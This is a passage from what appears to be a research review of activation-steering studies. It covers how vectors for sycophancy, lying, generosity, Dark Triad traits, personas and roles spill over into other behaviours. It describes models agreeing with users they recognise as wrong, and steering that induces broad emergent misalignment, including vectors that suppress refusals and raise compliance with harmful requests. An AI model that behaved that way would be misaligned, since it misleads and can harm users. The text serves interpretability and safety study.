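In work presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, Pandey finds a much closer link between sycophancy and falsehood than Genadi and colleagues do. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states a belief about a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true. The two tasks use different questions. For each task, Pandey measured how much each attention head's contribution to the residual stream changes when the claim is wrong instead of right.

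In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 most responsive heads were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared proportion ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Heads that respond to instructions to lie also overlapped with the sycophancy heads, by 25% to 74% in seven models. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that required no such judgement, the number of shared heads in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 to 5.

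Silencing the 13 shared heads raised Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model detects the user's mistake but agrees anyway, and that these heads control its deference to the user rather than its knowledge.

The two studies mean different things by a sycophancy direction, which may explain much of their disagreement. Genadi and colleagues contrast giving way with standing firm, whereas Pandey contrasts users who are wrong with users who are right, whether or not the model gives way. Both of Pandey's tasks therefore compare false claims with true ones, and heads that respond to false claims would rank highest in both. Deleting Pandey's direction in Gemma-2-27B raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%. This is consistent with the direction carrying a signal that the user is wrong, since deleting a tendency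 to agree should have lowered sycophancy. Models may thus use the same heads to detect errors in both tasks, while their response to those errors depends on something else.

Silencing the shared heads has different effects in other models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every false claim, and silencing the heads lowered its agreement by 61 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to backup pathways in larger models. The unchanged accuracy in Gemma-2-2B also fits poorly with the idea of a shared circuit, because both tasks activate the heads but apparently only resistance to the user depends on them.

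Shared heads don't guarantee crosstalk, because one head can write in many directions. Pandey shows this with opinions on questions that have no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Agreeing with an opinion involves many of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but the absolute cosine between the two directions is below 0.14. For sycophancy and lying, the cosines are between 0.43 and 0.81. Judging by geometry alone, a truth vector should affect factual sycophancy more than agreement with opinions.

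To test for crosstalk directly, Pandey first trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to be less sycophantic, which lowered their sycophancy rates from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%. Deleting the lying direction from the trained models then reduced sycophancy by a further 22% and 42%. This is the best evidence against a clean separation between truth and sycophancy, but it comes from deleting a direction in retrained models, whereas Genadi and colleagues added one to ordinary models. It is also hard to reconcile with the result from Gemma-2-27B, where deleting a related direction made sycophancy much worse.

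Even a vector that controls a behaviour well may capture only part of how the model normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and about 3,000 of some 70,000 connections between later components carried nearly all of the effect. They then ran the model twice on the same questions, first with instructions to be sycophantic and then with instructions not to be, and copied parts of the activations from the second run into the first. Copying only the part along the steering direction removed 30% of the difference between the runs in the model's preference for sycophantic answers, while copying everything except that part removed 49%.

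Steering a model towards truth could fail to reduce sycophancy, even if truthfulness and sycophancy depend on many of the same components, because much of what produces sycophancy lies outside the steered direction.

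## How do moral and antisocial directions interact with other behaviour?

Steering a model towards a moral or antisocial trait usually changes several related behaviours. Steering with a generosity vector can make a model more trusting, and steering with features linked to manipulation can make it more vengeful. Researchers also report that some behaviours, such as lying and party preference, don't change, but most of their tests could easily have missed a change.

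### Generosity in economic games

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to play the Dictator Game as a generous or a selfish person. In this game, a player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The researchers built a generosity vector from 655 sparse autoencoder features that differed between the two roles.

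The vector also changed the model's behaviour in other games, with no persona in the prompt. In the Trust Game, an investor gives money to a partner, who may return some of it. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also raised its contributions to a shared pot.

The results from the Ultimatum Game fit generosity less well. One player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. The vector raised the model's offers, but it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. A purely generous player would accept almost anything, so the vector seems to promote equal division as much as giving. It may also simply promote larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three numerical puzzles, and the model's answers barely changed. But each puzzle has a single right answer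 that the model may know well. A better test would be a game in which the generous choice is the smaller number, such as deciding how much to take from someone.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that an altruism vector changed a model's decisions as well as its rhetoric. Subtracting the vector made choices slightly more selfish at first, but at strengths beyond −2 the model's offers rose again. The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. The rise could also be due to damage from strong steering, since the model's stated reasoning sometimes contradicted its choices at high strengths.

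*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) tests whether a moral vector works only because good deeds look favourable in general. It compares a direction built from moral histories with one built from favourable histories unrelated to morality. The moral direction had the larger effect on the log-odds of the moral choice in 15 of 16 comparisons across eight models, each steered both ways.

### Political answers under emotion and ethics steering

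In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) steered models with emotion vectors while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that asks voters about policy statements and ranks parties by how well they match the voter's answers. In Mistral-7B, positive emotions pushed answers to the left and negative emotions pushed them to the right. The party ranking stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

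These results come from one model. Qwen-2.5-7B was locked into its answer on 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B on 95%, so steering had little room to show an effect in either model.

Hollbeck and colleagues conclude that the bias appears in concrete policy positions and not in partisan identity. But the questionnaire calculates its party ranking from the policy answers, so an unchanged ranking may only mean that too few answers changed. If a model's yes-or-no answers match one party on 24 of 40 statements and a rival on 16, the rival moves ahead only after five answers switch from the first party's position to its own. Four such switches would be a noticeable political shift but would not put the rival ahead in the ranking. The match scores used to calculate the ranking would be a more sensitive measure.

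A second experiment used a direction that contrasts duty-based ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with consequence-based ethics, which judges it by its results. Steering Mistral-7B along this direction changed its moral reasoning as predicted (p = 0.011), with a correlation of −0.97 between steering strength and the model's stance. It did not change the model's answers on either of two political tests. Steering Gemma-2-9B had no effect even on moral reasoning, so that result can't be used to judge whether the direction causes crosstalk.

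People on the left and the right both appeal to rules and to results, so it isn't obvious that this direction should affect politics. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a contrast more clearly linked to political views. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and psychologists associate an emphasis on authority with conservatism. The researchers steered 14 models from authority towards care and scored the models' answers to a questionnaire about personal values and one question about political ideology.

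The value scores moved as the theory predicts in 64 of 84 cases (76%). This looks better than the 50% expected by chance, but the cases are not independent because some scores combine others. Ideology moved in the predicted liberal direction in only four models, didn't change in four, and became more conservative in six.

One of the four successes was with the same version of Mistral-7B that the audit used, but steering moved its answer by only about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The slope was −0.26 points per unit of relative steering strength, and the largest strength was 0.2. The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to, since moral steering barely changed Mistral's politics in either.

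Yu and colleagues also tested general knowledge in 11 models, and scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. They did not measure refusal, bias or toxicity, but say moral steering may affect all three.

### What is in an ethics vector?

A vector named after an ethical theory may capture little of that theory. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for duty-based Kantian ethics and one for consequence-based utilitarianism. They computed each vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to apply the theory. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

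To find out whether each vector favours its own theory, they calculated

specificity = ½ {[K(v_K) − K(v_U)] + [U(v_U) − U(v_K)]}

where K and U are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, and v_K and v_U are the two vectors. If both vectors raise both scores by 0.2, each seems to work when tested alone, but specificity is zero.

In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, specificity in the main experiment was reliably below 1/12, the smallest difference the researchers considered useful. The two vectors sometimes produced the same answer word for word. Asking for a theory in the prompt worked far better, separating the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point.

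This happens because the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The part that distinguishes them makes up only 5 to 8% of their squared length, which implies a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90. The part they share resembles a request to apply some framework, regardless of which one. Vectors built similarly for optimistic and pessimistic tones did move answers towards their own tone, so the method doesn't always fail in this way.

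This matters for the audit, although the audit's vector contrasts the two kinds of ethics directly, which should cancel the shared part. When Xu and Sun steered along the remaining difference at its natural size, they recovered only about 10% of the separation that prompting gave, no more than with a random vector. Stronger steering recovered 25% to 40% before the text deteriorated too much. The audit's vector changed moral reasoning in Mistral, but if its effect was similarly weak, the unchanged political answers are weak evidence that ethics and politics are separate in the model.

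### What changes moral verdicts?

Steering can change how a model reasons about right and wrong without changing its verdict, or change the verdict without changing the reasoning. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) separated the two by asking about the same acts in terms of either a rule or their effects. One direction in the activations tracked how the question was framed, and another tracked whether the act was permissible. Readings along the two directions were almost uncorrelated across three models.

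Steering along the framing direction nevertheless changed Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts. For permissible acts, it raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.03 when the question mentioned a rule and lowered them by 0.64 when it mentioned effects. A general tendency to approve would have raised them in both cases. At a lower strength, the average shift was 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random vectors, so a fair part of the shift may come simply from disturbing the model's activations.

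The direction may also partly track wording. On 32 items with new phrasing, a probe identified the framing correctly 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) similarly report in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that their probes for five kinds of ethics depended partly on the templates of the test questions.

Steering vectors built for other purposes have mixed effects on moral judgement. Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusals changed scores on commonsense morality by about 10 points. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for relationships between people improved commonsense judgements but did not change accuracy on questions of duty and justice.

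Evidence on emotion comes mainly from prompts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding pride or fear to the description of a situation moves a model's rating of the act in opposite directions, with larger shifts in smaller models. But the added emotion might justify a different rating, since a person's feelings can be morally relevant. Steering with an emotion vector would avoid this problem because the description would stay the same.

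### Exploitation and deception in the Dark Triad study

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) makes the best-known claim that antisocial behaviours are separable. Berg and Lulla had Llama-3.3-70B respond to 140 questionnaire items about the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. The model responded to the items once as a ruthless persona and once as a kind one. Berg and Lulla looked for the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two sets of answers, and steered with three of them, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

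They tested the steered model with two personality questionnaires (one about empathy), 12 everyday scenarios, 20 moral dilemmas and a game about deception. The average score on the scenarios rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most antisocial. These are the items for which they describe the change:

| Scenario | No steering | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Report a colleague's error for personal advantage | 2.00 | 4.00 |
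| Claim credit for the team's work | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Let a favourable misunderstanding stand | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Retaliate for a public insult | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| Let a colleague take the blame | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conceal a car's defect from a buyer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Berg and Lulla class only the last two items as deception. They conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate pathways, and suggest that safety training has made honesty harder to disrupt.

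Both deception items started at the bottom of the scale, so their scores could only stay the same or rise. Prompting can raise them. When Berg and Lulla prompted the model to be deeply Machiavellian, it averaged 4.83 over the 12 scenarios, or 58 of a possible 60 points, so neither deception item can have scored below 3. Steering with the feature for acting without consequences also raised a score for ignoring bullying from the minimum of 1.00 to 2.00.

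But the steering was far weaker than the prompt, and all four items that rose in the table started at 2. A smaller change could also be hidden because the model answers with a single digit sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two answers. If steering raised the probability of answering 2 instead of 1 from 0.1% to 10% at a temperature of 1, the new odds of 1 to 9 would become 1 to 81 at 0.5, and a 2 would appear about 1.2% of the time. Five repeats, the number in this study, would most likely all give 1. Measuring the probability of each digit directly would reveal the change.

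The deception game can't show whether steering changes the model's willingness to deceive. In the game, the model knows the payoffs of two options and tells another player, who doesn't, which one is better. Its answers were the same under every kind of steering, and even under the Machiavellian prompt, which explicitly told it to manipulate people. They also stayed the same when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs, apparently because the model recommends option B by default.

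The result also depends on how the study classifies its items. It counts letting a favourable misunderstanding stand as exploitation, though this is arguably deception by silence, and steering raised its score by 1.60 points. Steering also changed the model's response to a moral dilemma about whether to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. On a broader definition of deception, steering increased it. The study shows that these features did not make the model willing to deceive in two particular scenarios, but this does not establish that exploitation and deception have separate pathways.

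The moral dilemmas come in ten pairs, and in each pair one version offers a greater benefit from the harm. Steering raised the share of harmful choices from 20% to about 50%. The model still rejected harm in five pairs that resemble the trolley problem, where hurting someone serves a greater good, such as swerving a car into one person to spare others. It switched to accepting harm in three other pairs, where Berg and Lulla say the harmful choice benefits the person making it.

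Nearly every intervention raised the share of harmful choices, which is a more serious problem. Subtracting the three features should have made the model kinder, but it raised harmful choices to 40% in one version of the dilemmas and 36% in the other. Features found by searching for words such as "narcissistic" raised them to 46% and 56%. Berg and Lulla report no random-vector control, so the results may mostly show that disturbing the model makes it accept more harm.

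Neither subtracting the features nor using the keyword features raised the scenario scores, so these scores are better evidence of specific crosstalk. The keyword features did make the model describe itself as darker on a questionnaire, which suggests that a change in self-description poorly predicts other changes.

The three features also had somewhat different effects when used alone. The manipulation feature raised exploitation but not aggression, while the feature for acting without consequences raised both aggression and callousness. Together, the three features raised the average by 0.77, less than the 0.85 total of their separate effects (0.19, 0.34 and 0.32). These figures don't support Berg and Lulla's description of the combined effect as more than the sum of its parts.

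### Broad harm from one example

An experiment on harmful code appears at first to show the opposite. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, tested whether a steering vector could have the same effect.

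Dunefsky adjusted a vector step by step until Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B became more likely to produce one particular piece of harmful code, rather than averaging differences between examples. Four such vectors, each fitted to a different piece of code, all made harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely. For example, when the model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, 2 to 27 of 100 answers mentioned surveillance, depending on the vector, compared with none without steering.

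The code vectors alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector that suppresses refusal. The second vector alone caused much less harm than the combination, so the code vectors contributed something. Replacing them with random vectors of the same size would show how much of that contribution depends on harmful code.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a similarly broad effect in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Steering with a vector taken from a model trained on insecure code led to more harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested.

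These results are compatible with the unchanged deception scores in the Dark Triad study, because a general harmfulness score rises if a vector makes a model more aggressive or domineering, even without making it more willing to lie. Berg and Lulla's features also look broad by that standard, since they increased exploitation, aggression, grandiosity and callousness. Dunefsky didn't score deception separately, so a direct comparison would require running the code vectors through the same scenarios.

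The breadth of the effect also depends on steering strength. With one of the vectors, moderate steering mostly produced general talk of control and suppression, while stronger steering introduced code and hacking regardless of the question. Dunefsky speculates that under weak steering the question still determines what the answer is about, so only the general idea of bad behaviour fits, whereas strong steering overrides the question.

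The four code vectors had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.37 with one another, which casts doubt on the simplest explanation for such broad harm, a single "bad behaviour" direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give stronger reasons for doubt in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different harmful data. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the average between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model behave worse.

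Li and colleagues also found that the harm decreased as questions became less like the training data. They measured each question's distance from that data in the original model's activations, and the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If steering vectors behave the same way, whether crosstalk looks broad or narrow will depend partly on which questions the experimenter asks.

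## Do personality and persona vectors move together?

Steering a model towards one personality trait often changes others, though usually by much less. Researchers disagree about how independent the traits are, partly because some tests left the traits little room to change. Sycophancy doesn't seem to be tied to any single trait. Vectors for roles such as sceptic and judge can reduce it about as much as a vector built to do so, although they are almost at right angles to that vector.

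### How a pipeline builds a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as evil, sycophancy or humour. In 2025, Chen and colleagues published an automated pipeline that builds one from a written description of the trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues applied the pipeline to Qwen2.5-7B in *PERSONA* (2026).

First, a strong language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a marking guide. In each pair, one prompt asks for the trait and the other suppresses it. For the trait "consistent", one prompt asks for traditional, established methods and the other asks for novel ones. Qwen then answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt. The vector is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets of answers. The remaining questions are used to test whether steering with the vector produces the trait, which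 a judge scores from 0 to 100.

The pipeline also discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*). This filter doesn't check for other traits. If a model told to be evil also becomes rude, its rude answers will pass, and the evil vector will be partly a rudeness vector.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some sign of such a link. They extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during its initial training, and the evil and impolite vectors changed direction in parallel. Yet later fine-tuning on example conversations made steering towards impoliteness less effective and steering towards evil more effective, so the two traits don't always change together. The researchers measured each vector's effect only on its own trait, so their results don't show whether the evil vector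 makes OLMo ruder.

### Traits that shift together in fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predict and control the personality changes that follow narrow fine-tuning, such as training on insecure code. It argues that such training moves a model along the evil direction because this is easier than learning only to write insecure code. As with warmth training, these changes are not strictly crosstalk, since fine-tuning can alter many traits at once for separate reasons.

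*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) gives figures for seven traits after fine-tuning. It runs the answers of the original and the fine-tuned model through the original model, then calculates

shift = mean[(a(y′) − a(y)) · v] / SD[a(y) · v]

where y and y′ are the original and fine-tuned answers, a is the original model's activations on them, and v is the trait direction. After fine-tuning on human answers, the shift was +2.4 for impolite, +2.1 for apathetic, +1.6 for humorous and +1.5 for evil, while optimism fell. Two other kinds of training kept all seven traits within about 0.3 of their original values.

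The four increases could come from a change in tone. People probably write more bluntly than chatbots do, and if the trait directions overlap, that difference alone would raise several scores. The scores may also be weak evidence about behaviour. The sycophancy direction barely distinguished answers that mainly pushed back against the user from answers that didn't push back at all, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

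### PERSONA's case for near-independence

Feng and colleagues make the strongest case that personality traits can be steered separately. They built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The two ends of agreeableness, for example, are "compassionate" and "self-interested".

In their main test of independence, they added the "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength of 1 and varied the strength of the "compassionate" vector. In a separate test, they steered with "nervous" alone and also measured carelessness, because those two vectors have a cosine of 0.601. These are the judge's scores:

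| Steered trait | Measured trait | Strength −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate (with outgoing at 1) | Agreeableness | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Compassionate (with outgoing at 1) | Extraversion | 84.2 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Nervous | Nervousness | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Nervous | Carelessness | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

Over five neighbouring layers, each unit of compassion raised agreeableness by an average of 5.3 points and extraversion by only 0.6. Feng and colleagues conclude that the two vectors are causally independent.

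This test was easy to pass because both scores had limited room to rise. Agreeableness started at 91 out of 100, and extraversion started at 85 because the outgoing vector had already raised it from 45.4.

Both traits had plenty of room to fall, but the downward results suggest that the two vectors interact. Subtracting the compassion vector alone lowered compassion by 19 points, from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector added, the same subtraction lowered agreeableness by only 5.7 points. If the two experiments used the same questions and scale, as the nearly identical starting scores suggest, the outgoing vector prevented most of the fall. Varying compassion without the outgoing vector would be a better test, because extraversion would start near the middle of the scale.

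The side effect is easier to see for nervous and careless. Between strengths 0 and 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. For compassion and extraversion, the supposedly independent pair, the figure is 11%. Once we allow for how little compassion steering changed agreeableness, that pair therefore looks only somewhat more independent than the correlated one.

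Some of the rise in carelessness may be a scoring error, because the judge could be rating flustered answers as careless. Three human experts' ratings agreed closely with the judge's (average correlation 0.91). But the experts rated each answer only for the trait that Feng and colleagues were steering, so their ratings can't show whether the judge confuses two traits.

Other pairs overlap even more. The cosine is 0.751 for calm and dependable, 0.635 for outgoing and careless, and −0.714 for calm and careless. Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as that calm people are reliable. That may be right, but overlaps this large make "approximately orthogonal" a generous description of the whole set.

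Their better-supported claim is that side effects add up predictably. At strength 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. But this is one combination at one strength, and a broader set of traits would be a better test. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, describes earlier persona-vector studies as each covering only a narrow range.

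Personality steering also changed how often Qwen complied with harmful requests. The rate rose from 25.3% without steering to 29.8% with the inventive vector and 29.1% with the careless one, and fell to 21.1% with the nervous vector and 20.5% with the consistent one. Inventive and consistent are opposite ends of openness, so their opposite effects are reassuring.

The trait vectors in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fit the result for nervousness but not the one for carelessness. According to *Persona Non Grata* (2026), neuroticism is the only Big Five trait whose vector points toward refusal in that model. The vector for conscientiousness, the opposite of carelessness, points furthest away from refusal, which would make a careful model more compliant.

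### How similar are the Big Five directions?

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, reached a different conclusion from Feng and colleagues. They built one direction for each Big Five trait from conversations labelled high or low on it, and found these cosines:

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
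| Conscientiousness | | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.479 |

Neuroticism has a negative cosine with every other trait, and all the other cosines are positive. If we reversed neuroticism and called it emotional stability, all ten cosines would be positive. One possible explanation is that each direction partly separates an attractive personality from an unattractive one.

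*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) contrasts this dependence with the orthogonal approach of Feng and colleagues. Some of the apparent disagreement in this field may come from averaging cosines, because positive and negative values cancel out. *Persona Non Grata* calls its Big Five vectors weakly correlated because their average cosine is about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. The ten cosines in the table average only 0.01, but their average absolute value is 0.39. Particular traits can therefore overlap strongly even when the average cosine is near zero.

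Bhandari and colleagues also found that three axes captured between 93% and 96% of the variation among the five directions in four models. The usual calculation first subtracts the average direction, so three axes would capture 75% of the variation even if the five directions were perpendicular and equal in length. The directions share structure, but the reported figures should be compared with 75% rather than zero. Trying to make the directions fully independent weakened the steering.

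The similarity table doesn't show how much steering one trait changes another, because Bhandari and colleagues scored each steered model only on the trait they were steering. One of their sample answers does suggest crosstalk. When they steered a model away from conscientiousness and asked about an essay, it first proposed to improvise, then wrote that it would probably fail and couldn't think straight. The answer sounds neurotic as well as careless, and the neuroticism and conscientiousness directions do overlap.

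They also ran a broad knowledge test on three models. Steering towards agreeableness lowered the score in all three, and steering away raised it. Ministral-8B scored 72.0% without steering, 67.5% with more agreeableness and 73.8% with less. The changes in the other two models were about a point or less and could be chance, but the pattern matches Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmer models make more mistakes.

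### Measuring all five traits at once

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how steering one Big Five trait affects the others. They steered 13 models towards and away from each trait, at strengths from zero up to the most effective one. At each strength, they asked the model what it would do in everyday situations and scored its answers on all five traits.

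The steered trait changed roughly linearly with steering strength in 96% of cases, and the other traits did so in 56%.

It is harder to tell how far they changed. Blas and colleagues summarise the side effects in a leakage score, which is, for example, 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B. They describe it as the average movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but their formula averages correlations. A straight-line rise of a hundredth of a point therefore counts as much as a straight-line rise of a whole point. The researchers also included only trends that were already close to straight, which nearly guaranteed high correlations.

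Another weakness is that Blas and colleagues, when searching for the best steering strength, scored answers with small classifiers trained on the same statements they used to build the vectors. If the statements for two traits share vocabulary, the classifiers' scores for both traits could change when only the wording of the answers has changed.

Blas and colleagues also compared the side effects with how traits correlate in people. Psychologists often group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism as stability, and extraversion and openness as plasticity. The models matched the predicted relationship between two traits in 46% of cases. The researchers steered each of the two traits in both directions, and counted a match only if the other trait moved as predicted in all four tests. If the movements were random and independent, about 6% of cases would match, so the models resemble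 people more than chance would predict, but not closely.

Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness matched in only one. Extraversion and openness matched in four, although they have the highest cosine similarity in Bhandari and colleagues' table. This suggests that a similarity table from one experiment may not predict the side effects in another. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and vectors.

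### Is sycophancy a mixture of traits?

If personality traits overlap, a behaviour such as sycophancy might combine several of them. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) proposed this in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* and compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six HEXACO traits. HEXACO resembles the Big Five model of personality but adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty.

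In four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, sycophancy was most similar to extraversion. It was also notably similar to honesty-humility, but had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality.

The link between extraversion and sycophancy fits the evidence from emotion steering. HEXACO's description of extraverts includes enthusiasm and positive feelings, and steering with positive emotion vectors raises sycophancy in larger models. The extraversion and sycophancy directions could therefore share a positive emotion component.

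Honesty-humility is more puzzling. HEXACO describes people who score low on it as flatterers, but Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty might make a model more sycophantic. However, one of their proposed recipes for sycophancy subtracts modesty, on the grounds that people who want to look good may flatter others strategically.

Jain and colleagues only compared directions and left the steering experiments for later, so none of this shows that any trait causes sycophancy. They also wanted more varied examples, since shared wording could make two vectors look alike. A simple test of causation would be to steer with the extraversion vector and count how often the model endorses false claims.

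### Sceptics, judges and peacekeepers

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors built for something else can change sycophancy. They used role vectors from an existing library instead of trait vectors. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it answers as its usual assistant. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

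They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The main measure is

log P(agreeing answer) − log P(other answer)

The table shows how much steering changed this preference, in percentage points of agreement. Without steering, Gemma agreed 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%.

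| Vector | Gemma: preference | Gemma: rate | Qwen: preference | Qwen: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The three critical roles reduced the preference for agreeing by, on average, 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Counting the models' choices instead reverses the order, with about 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The judge vector explains much of the difference, since it weakened Qwen's preference for agreeing without changing many of its answers.

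The evidence is better for Gemma, where the critical roles lowered the preference by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than the average random vector did. In Qwen, the difference was only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, so part of the roles' effect may come from disturbing the model. The same is true of the sycophancy vector.

All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with cosines between −0.17 and 0.17. In Gemma, adding the vectors for the critical roles reduced sycophancy even though their cosines with the sycophancy vector were zero or slightly positive. Kelkar and colleagues caution that two vectors can be perpendicular at one layer and still work through the same mechanism later in the model. A small overlap can also have a large effect.

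Agreeing less with opinions doesn't make a model more accurate, and a contrarian model might start denying facts. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It gave the correct fact in all 16 cases without steering, and also when steered towards the sceptic or the judge. With the devil's advocate vector, three answers were unclear. The test was small, and the AI reviewer's grading wasn't blind to which vector had produced each answer.

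Agreeable roles had almost no effect on sycophancy in Gemma, though they might be expected to increase it if critical roles reduce it. The peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator vectors changed the preference by between −0.05 and +0.10. Qwen is a poor test because it already agreed so often. The pacifist vector also made it repeat itself, and the researchers steered it away from the other two roles, not towards them.

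The peacekeeper results also count against the idea that any departure from the usual assistant reduces sycophancy. The peacekeeper vector is such a departure, and in Gemma it is more similar to the judge vector (cosine 0.65) than the sceptic or devil's advocate vectors are. Yet the judge vector lowered Gemma's preference for agreeing by 0.56, about ten times as much as the peacekeeper vector did.

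A role's name doesn't reliably show which way to steer to reduce sycophancy, either. Kelkar and colleagues also tested vectors for a scientist and a contrarian, which they left out of the averages above. Gemma became less sycophantic when steered towards either role, whereas Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them.

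## Can the angle between two directions predict crosstalk, and does removing the overlap stop it?

The angle between two steering vectors poorly predicts whether steering with one will change the behaviour associated with the other. Also estimating how later layers process the change improves the prediction somewhat. Making the vectors perpendicular has mostly failed to remove crosstalk, and the more promising remedies have rarely been tested on other behaviours.

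### How much does cosine explain?

The simple theory is that adding either of two vectors that point nearly the same way should change a model's behaviour in nearly the same way, and that adding a vector perpendicular to another should not change the behaviour the other controls. Researchers rely on this theory when they compare a new vector with a model's refusal direction and take a low cosine similarity as a sign that steering with the new vector is unlikely to affect refusal.

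Ong and colleagues tested the theory on their matrix of 67 behaviours. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a straight line relating cosine to side effect for the remaining pairs, and used that line to predict the effects involving the missing behaviour. They then calculated

R² = 1 − Σ (M − M̂)² / Σ (M − M̄)²

where M is a measured effect, M̂ is the predicted one and M̄ is the average effect. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

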